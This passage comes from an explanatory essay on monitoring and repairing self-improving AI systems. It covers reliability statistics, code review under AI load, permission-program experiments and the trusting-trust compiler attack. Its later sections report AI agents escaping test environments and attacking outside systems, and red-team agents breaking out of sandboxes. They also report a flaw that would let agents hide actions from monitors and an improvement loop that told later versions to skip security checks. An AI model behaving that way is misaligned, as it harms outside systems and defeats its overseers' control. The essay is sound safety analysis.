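to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The monitor can't wait until the car is 40 metres from the wall, though, because the car keeps moving between checks and may also accelerate. If it checks every tenth of a second, and the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, the car could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch at about 43 metres. If it checks only once a second, it has to switch at about 74 metres.

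The driving program can be as complicated as its makers like and can change every minute, but it can't drive into the wall as long as three conditions hold.

A monitor can keep the car safe only if people know the safe region. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car only half as fast, and the stopping distance from 20 metres per second would be 80 metres. A monitor that switched to braking at 43 metres would work as designed, but the car would still crash. The safe region also has to account for anything else that can happen, such as another car following behind.

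The switch has to come in time, and calculating when depends on the car's greatest possible acceleration. A new version of the software that could get more power out of the engine would make the calculation wrong. The calculation also has to include the time needed to detect the state and apply the brakes.

The driving program must also be unable to alter the monitor, the simple controller, or the measurements they use. If it can edit the car's speed reading, it can keep the monitor from detecting unsafe driving without access to anything else.

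These conditions are realistic for machines that obey well-understood physical laws, but much harder to meet for a research agent that writes code and uses the internet. Nobody has a formula for how close such an agent is to doing something irreversible, and there may be no simple controller that can take over its work. Stopping it might be safe in an isolated test environment, but not if it has left a database half updated. Parts of the agent's job can still fit the design. Sorting does, for example, when a judge program checks each output and the old routine is kept in reserve.

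### How much a clean record proves

A month without alarms is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which is below 5% when λ is greater than about 3/T. After T hours without a failure, people can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/T. The same rule of thumb applies to trials, with T as the number of trials without a failure.

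Aviation authorities expect failures that would destroy an aircraft to occur no more than about once per billion hours. To support that rate, a single program would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Less demanding targets are feasible. The owners of the payments program might accept one failure a year, which three years without a failure would support.

If a program changes daily, each version runs for only 24 hours. If a version has no failures in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/24, or 0.125 failures per hour, which is one every eight hours. The table shows the bound for failure-free periods of different lengths.

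| What ran without a failure | Total hours | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One version, replaced after 2.4 hours | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| One version for a day | 24 | 0.125 |
| One version for a year | 8,766 | 0.00034 |
| 1,000 copies of one version for a day | 24,000 | 0.000125 |
| 125 million copies of one version for a day | 3 billion | 0.000000001 |

The copies have to receive different inputs, typical of real use, or they will only repeat the same test. "Without a failure" also has to mean that nothing went wrong, because the faulty payments routine could run all day without a recorded failure if no customer complained.

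Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* sets a still stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

One exception is a system that handles only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can cover about 99 years of use in an hour, and the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 1.3 years. A routine that sorts payments once a night might qualify. But the test inputs have to resemble real ones, and each answer has to be checked, which can take much longer than running the program.

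Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean record. If she starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is, and it runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

T/(T + *t*)

With no other evidence, a version that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again. After one day without failure, its chance of getting through a year is about 0.3%. An observer would need about 2.7 years of clean running to be 99.9% confident about the next 24 hours. She might reasonably be more confident if she had other evidence, such as a proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining test results with evidence about a program's structure and how people built it would help, but not enough to support the most extreme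 targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a separate paper by Littlewood, calls the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but these results show that people can't learn this by watching it run.

### A record of improvement

If a self-improving program gets better with each version, its past improvement might count in its favour. Engineers have tried to predict the reliability of ordinary software from its past improvement. They remove bugs one at a time, record how often each version fails, and extend the trend to the latest version.

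Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their aviation target once people had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across all six programs, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

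The prediction also assumes that the trend holds in a range where nobody has measured it. We have less reason to assume this about a system that rewrites itself than about one that people repair, because a rewrite can add faults as well as remove them. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate for each input, and noted that if the rate varied with time, testing would have to be repeated for every time of interest. They concluded that if the problem is intractable with a constant rate, it can't be expected to be easier with a changing one.

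### When evidence carries over to the next version

If someone proves that a new version behaves exactly like the old one in every respect that matters, the old version's record still applies. A change that only makes a routine faster might qualify, as long as nothing else depends on the routine's timing.

Evidence about parts that haven't changed also remains valid after a rewrite, provided they are isolated from the parts that have changed and still receive the same kinds of input. Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's alignment routine unchanged, but the routine's good record on Ariane 4 was little evidence that it would work on a faster rocket.

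Another advantage of a fixed monitor is that its record can build up while the program changes. The number of times it has had to act matters more than the hours it has been switched on. If a monitor has worked in all 10 emergencies so far, we can be 95% confident only that it fails in no more than 26% of such emergencies. To show with the same confidence that it fails in at most one in 1,000, people would have to stage about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If it passes that test and the program causes an emergency every 100 hours, serious failures should occur at most about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. That is far better than anyone could show by watching one version for a day. But the estimate holds only if the staged emergencies resemble the real ones, and a new version may cause a kind that nobody staged.

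A second monitor would multiply the protection only if the two failed independently, which Butler and Finelli show is hard to establish. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. Two monitors built on the same language model may well miss the same things, because they share that model's weaknesses.

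Finally, people can treat the versions as samples from the process that produces them. If 1,000 daily versions have each run without a failure, the chance that the next one fails during its day is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the next version comes from the same process, under the same conditions, as the earlier ones. That is reasonable if the system makes similar small changes every day, but it's false if the system has just rewritten the procedure that proposes changes. This evidence is therefore weakest for recursive self-improvement.

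### Whether people can keep up

Human monitors can notice things that no rule covers, but they can review only a limited amount. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

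The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The number of changes with no human reviewer grew faster than their share of all changes. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026, it was making about 310 changes for every 100 it had made then, and about 99 of those had no human reviewer, roughly nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

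A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it, since good code may need no comment. The quality measures in He and colleagues' study also held steady. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers can't reverse a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A fault like the missing payments could go unnoticed for months without affecting any of these figures.

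The company was only one case, chosen partly because it had unlimited access to AI tools, and its AI was writing ordinary software rather than rewriting itself. The pressure would be similar if a company's AI worked on its own scaffold, but the changes could come much faster. Chen and colleagues distinguish between systems where a person reviews each change and systems where people only audit the outcomes. In less than a year, the company in the study moved some way from reviewing each change towards only auditing outcomes, while its target still counted only merged changes.

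*The End of Code Review*, a 2026 position paper, calls the combination of AI coding and human review a dead end, because the review queue grows as AI raises productivity, until review becomes a formality. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that people step in only when the agent is uncertain or the change is above a stated level of risk.

Having people review only the changes that the agent flags would use their time better, but it relies heavily on the agent's choice of what to flag. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes a day, 10 of them harmful, and the agent flags 50, including 9 of the harmful ones. People can examine 50 changes carefully, but the tenth harmful change goes into service unseen. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of past bugs. If the agent flagged harmful changes at that rate, people would see only about 3 of the 10. They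 could estimate the miss rate by also reviewing a random sample of the changes that the agent didn't flag.

### Alarms that are usually false

People also watch less carefully when a machine is usually right. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the job of watching for rare failures, which they do badly. After about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they no longer practise them.

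Real problems are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose one change in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 changes it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. If the system makes ten changes a day, the person who answers the alarms will see about three false ones a month and wait nearly three years for a real one. By then she'll have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, as the Therac-25's operator did.

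A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful changes. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. This gives the screeners something to find and measures how often they find it. Planting faults among a system's changes could do the same for the people who review them.

In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" if they can't check AI agents' work in time. He suggests measuring oversight by "how long it takes for human engineers to notice a problem" and recognise how serious it is. This delay is more informative than the number of approvals, and people can compare it with the speed of change. If a system changes ten times a day and a fault takes 20 days to notice, about 200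 more changes will have been made by then.

### Abilities that nobody was watching for

Yampolskiy, who has argued that people can't fully control a superintelligence, also argues in *On Monitorability of AI* (2024) that people can't reliably foresee some of an advanced system's abilities by monitoring it. New abilities can emerge without warning, and people don't understand such systems well enough to predict them. They may therefore learn of a dangerous ability only when the system uses it.

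This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to watch a self-improving system and stop it just before it becomes dangerous. But the problem lies in predicting abilities, which many monitors don't need to do. Schneider's monitor blocks a forbidden message whether or not anyone knew the program could write it. The car's monitor doesn't predict how well the next version will drive. For these monitors to work, people need to know which actions to forbid and how the system could carry them out.

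Yampolskiy could reply that a new ability may let the system carry out a forbidden action in a way the monitor doesn't cover. If the system learned to send data by varying how much power it used, for example, a monitor on the network connection would record nothing. A monitor's guarantee therefore depends on a list of possible actions that may be incomplete. That's a good reason to give a system few connections to the outside world, since people can examine a small number more thoroughly. Monitoring with an incomplete list can still reduce the risk, because a system that has to find an unlisted route is more restricted than one that can use any route.

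His argument is strongest for harms that people can recognise only by understanding what a system is trying to do. A monitor can block access to a file, but no simple rule can identify a misleading research result or a subtle weakness in a successor's code. Some developers look for warning signs in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

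Stopping the agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 probably would not have required that kind of understanding. A rule against connections from the test environment to outside systems is the kind of safety property that Schneider showed a monitor can enforce, provided that every connection passes through the monitor.

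## What stopping, rolling back and redesigning can guarantee

Monitoring helps only if people can act on what it finds. The usual plan is to stop a program that misbehaves, go back to an earlier version, and redesign whatever went wrong. People do this with ordinary software every day, and it doesn't require them to foresee the fault. For the plan to work, though, five things have to be true:

- Someone notices the fault in time.
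- People can undo the harm or live with it.
- A good version survives, and people know which one it is.
- The repair works.
- The system doesn't obstruct the repair.

If each of these five conditions has a 90% chance of being true for a given fault, independently of the others, all five are true only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). They aren't independent, because a fault that goes unnoticed for months does more harm and leaves more versions to search through.

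Nobody has shown how to make a capable system reliably corrigible, so there is no guarantee that an advanced system won't obstruct its own repair. A program can also block a repair without having any goal. The payments program blocked one when its gate rejected a correct routine because the routine differed from the faulty one.

### What a rollback restores

Suppose the payments program has changed ten times a day, and its owners discover the missing payments after 20 days. If they saved all 200 versions, they can find the bad change in at most eight tests. They give the list 3, 1, 3 to a version from the middle of the period and check whether it loses the second 3. The result rules out half of the versions, and they repeat the test on the remaining half.

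Operators then have to decide how much to undo. Going back to the last good version discards everything the program has changed since, which may include repairs to other faults. Removing only the bad change keeps the rest, but some of the later changes may depend on the one removed.

A rollback also restores only the program. The lost payments stay lost unless the owners kept the original lists. If a later version stored amounts in cents instead of euros, the old version would read 500 cents as 500 euros. The owners could restore the old data too, but they would lose every genuine payment recorded since that data was saved. Effects outside the program are even harder to reverse. People can replace a leaked password, but whoever has read a leaked medical record will still know what it says.

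Rollback therefore works best for a system whose effects stay inside a test environment. Designers can extend it somewhat to other systems by delaying irreversible actions, for example by holding outgoing payments for a day. A one-day hold would not have helped with a fault that took 20 days to notice.

### A shortcut that became unsafe

Even when a good version survives, the system may not go back to it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens. A language model repeatedly rewrote small programs that decide whether to carry out protected actions, such as writing a file or using a tool that needs approval. Its usual instruction was to make the program use fewer resources without weakening any permission rule. In each round it proposed two new versions, and tests determined which versions could run. A separate record of each program's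 actions kept programs from passing by hiding what they did or by refusing every request.

Each history started with a correct program. In one task, that program checks with the service for permission before every action. A full permission check takes 12 units and the action takes 1, so ten requests take 130. An optimised version does the full check once and stores the answer. Before each action, it then checks only whether the version number of its permission has changed, which takes 1 unit. Ten requests now take 12 + 10 + 10 = 32 units, and the program passes every test.

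Now suppose the service introduces delegated permission. Ana shares a folder with Ben, who shares it with the agent. If Ana withdraws Ben's access, the agent loses its right to open the folder too, but the version number of the agent's own permission stays the same. The optimised program therefore keeps opening the folder, while the original program stops because it requests a full check every time.

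The shortcut was correct under the old rules, much as Ariane 5's alignment routine was correct on Ariane 4. Tests written before delegation existed could not have exposed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories in which a change like this arrived after four rounds, using three models as editors. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse work they should have done, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original, unoptimised program stayed correct in all 72 histories.

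GPT's record is surprising because in other runs, where the rules never changed, all 792 versions it put into service were correct. It may have been better at finding shortcuts that depended on the current rules. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with Casbin, a real program for enforcing permissions, the unsafe programs came from Sonnet's histories instead.

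### How old scores kept unsafe programs running

Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier versions with their test scores, and use the scores to choose between them. To see how such an archive works after the rules change, Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories using parts of real systems. Half used OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and half used the functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine that score versions, update the archive and choose which version to modify.

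The new rule took effect after eight rounds. When the system chose programs by their old scores, it kept the same unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories, even after 100 rounds. The archive in each of those 22 histories contained a correct program.

In one of these histories, the program from round 3 had the best stored score in the archive, 0.108, but would have scored zero under the new rule. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were in the same archive with lower stored scores, so the system never chose them. When the researchers recalculated the scores, the system switched to the program from round 13 before anyone wrote new code.

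For a fair comparison of the two policies, copies of each history continued from round 20 to round 60 with either old or fresh scores. The main tests covered the new rule. The independent tests combined events in ways the system had not encountered during development.

| Scores used | Unsafe on main tests | Fully correct on main tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
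|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Fresh | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The programs that were neither unsafe nor fully correct made other errors, such as refusing permitted work.

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, so the outdated decision stored for request B looked current. None of the main tests made the requests in that order. Fresh scores correct mistakes about which tests a program has passed, but they can't reveal a fault that no test covers.

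The effect of fresh tests also depends on which version has to pass them. In the set of 72 histories, when only the version chosen for further editing had to pass the new tests, all 22 unsafe programs kept running. When the version chosen to run had to pass them, every running program was safe on the main tests, even though some of the versions chosen for editing were not.

### When the gate rejects everything

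A system can also keep running a faulty program even when the rules haven't changed and its tests are up to date. Suppose the gate tests the current version and two proposed replacements, and all three fail. Many loops replace the current version only with a better one, so they leave it running even though the gate has detected the fault.

Zhang and colleagues compared two policies for when the gate rejects every proposed repair: keeping the current version or returning to the original program. Both policies were given the same failed program, proposals and test results. GPT and Sonnet each tried to repair 42 failed programs, and the gate rejected every proposal in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current version left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original restored safety.

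A gate therefore needs a rule for what runs when nothing passes. One option is validated rollback, which returns to an earlier version only if that version passes the current tests. If no version passes, the system pauses. Earlier versions need retesting because their certificates can be out of date. In the 72 histories with a new rule, 20 of the programs that had most recently passed the old tests were unsafe under the new ones.

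In another experiment, a new requirement made every saved version invalid, including the original. The editor produced a working program after one round in 23 of 24 histories and after two rounds in the other one. Pausing prevented the only unsafe round but also stopped all permitted work during that time, which for the payments program would mean that nobody got paid that day.

Repairs also worked better when the models edited the original program instead of the failed version. After three models had worked on the 42 failed programs for six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with 1 when they edited the original. A faulty program may lead the model to keep the assumption that caused the fault. The difference almost disappeared with GPT and Sonnet, which repaired nearly all the programs either way, but some of their programs still ran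 unsafely before the repair was ready.

### What safe improvement costs

Strict testing would be of little use if it prevented all improvement. In the main study, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 histories for 12 rounds, and the rules did not change.

| Method | Fully correct at the end | Average reduction in running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seek lower cost, with full tests only from round 4 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
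| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |

The two safer methods saved about 17 percentage points less, but the larger savings came partly from programs that skipped necessary checks. These figures exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch before being replaced, testing cost more than the improvements saved. At 100 batches per version, validated rollback reduced the total cost by about 35%. There may therefore be a financial reason to test a system less when it changes very quickly.

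The results come from small permission tasks with clear rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they started with correct programs, kept the editing models fixed and assumed that the tests checked the rules correctly. In a less artificial test with airline and retail dialogues, they found no clear sign that repeated changes made unauthorised actions more common.

The experiments also didn't test whether the system could notice that the rules had changed, because the researchers gave it the new documentation and tests at the same moment. A company whose supplier changes a service without notice would have to discover the change itself. The programs also had no influence over the gate, the archive or the fallback rule, so the results offer little evidence about a system that can edit them. The experiments do show that detecting a fault and having a repair available are not enough, even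 in a system that does nothing to resist.

### How often repairs are wrong

People often make mistakes when they repair software. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems, including Linux. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of different parts of a program, 39% of the fixes were incorrect. The fault behind the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler was a concurrency bug.

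Developers who had never edited the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This doesn't prove that inexperience caused the errors, since they might have made a similar share of the correct fixes. But Yin and colleagues also found that the developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes usually didn't know enough about the code. If a system has rewritten itself 200 times, everyone who tries to repair it may know too little about its code.

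A bad repair can also start a chain. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, look at cases where a change that restores one broken feature breaks another. Suppose each repair causes *m* new faults on average, and each of those needs a repair too. The expected number of repairs for one original fault is then

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is less than 1. If *m* is 0.2, people need 1.25 repairs on average. If it is 0.9, they need 10. If it reaches 1, the expected number has no limit, and they would do better to go back to an old version or start again. Ordinary software seems to be well below that point, or developers would never finish. No one has measured *m* for a system that also goes on changing itself while people repair it.

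### How far to trust a version that should be better

People usually believe a repaired version is better than the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how much the old version's record can count in favour of the new one. Engineers have long reasoned this way about mechanical parts, but this is harder to do with software. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose a method that is conservative about anything the assessor doesn't know.

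A simplified calculation shows why caution makes sense. Suppose the old version fails on one day in 1,000, and the owners are 90% sure that the new one is at least as good. They know nothing about how it behaves if they are wrong, so at worst it fails every day. The chance that it fails tomorrow could then be as high as

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%

which is about a hundred times the old rate. After 100 days without a failure, the worst case is only about 0.14%, because a version that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then. A system that replaces itself daily never gets those 100 days. To bring the worst case on the first day down to 0.2%, the owners would need to be 99.9% sure that the new version is no worse, and they could hardly get that from a gate that runs 200 tests.

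Another reason to keep old versions is that going back to one with a long clean record, under the same conditions as that record, requires much less trust than installing a new repair.

### When the system under repair built the tools

The tools used to repair a program may have the same fault as the program itself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made this point in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes how an attacker can exploit this.

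People often use a compiler to compile its own next version. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new compiler it produced. He could then delete both alterations from the source, so that anyone inspecting it would find nothing wrong. Recompiling that source with the altered compiler would still produce another altered compiler.

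Wheeler reports that Thompson used this attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Redesigning the source would not have helped them, because the fault was in the tool that turned the source into a program.

Wheeler demonstrates an answer that Henry Spencer first posted in 1998. It uses the suspect compiler, A, and a second compiler, T, preferably one that other people wrote independently.

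1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, X, differs from A bit by bit, because T translates in its own way. But X should behave as the source describes.
2. Compile the same source code again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A. If they are identical, the source is an accurate description of A.

The method works because two faithful translations of the same compiler should produce the same output from the same input. If A matches its source, then A and X are both faithful translations, and each should produce an exact copy of A when it compiles that source. If A contains hidden code, that code won't appear in Y unless T inserts it too. T can be slow, and can even contain other malicious code, as long as this doesn't affect the result.

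A match doesn't show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it. The method also depends on the compilers always producing identical output from the same input.

In a self-modifying system, version 40 may write the tests or review tools that people use to repair version 41, so a fault could persist even without an attacker. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system whose improvement procedure is editable. The researchers included tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a program normally rejects. The improvement procedure added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

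Pu and colleagues also warn that a system may be able to modify the procedures used to audit it and roll it back. They note that there is little evidence about whether repairs last once a system starts changing itself again.

People can apply the same idea to a scaffold by rebuilding it with tools that the system never touched, such as copies saved before it first ran. The idea doesn't work well for learned parameters, because training usually doesn't produce exactly the same numbers twice and no readable source states what they should be. The nearest substitute is to have a model from another developer review the work, which helps only to the extent that the two models have different weaknesses.

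### Two pauses at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused part of its work to repair its safeguards. The first pause followed the July incident, when agents left a test environment and attacked outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as a further reason early evidence suggesting that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

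Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When the company announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did work on customer products.

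The redesign included stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This avoids leaving a suspect program running because nobody has found a replacement, though the program can still do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and says the security work caused "great cost and delays".

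The August redesign did not prevent a second escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI was still moving work to its new safeguards in August, so it isn't clear whether those safeguards failed or were not yet in place. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

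During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's setup of its own services. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found, and says it found no easy route to the internet that its monitors would also have missed.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so users kept running the faulty one for months. As in the archives that Zhang and colleagues studied, a correct version existed but was not in use.

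The pauses show that a company can stop an expensive project and repair some of what went wrong. They were a fairly easy case because OpenAI was mainly stopping its own research and training, not a service customers relied on. It also could not undo everything. The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

It is harder to say whether the fixes worked. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

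OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, though similar models may miss the same flaws. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not safeguard sufficiently, but for now the company itself decides when that is the case.
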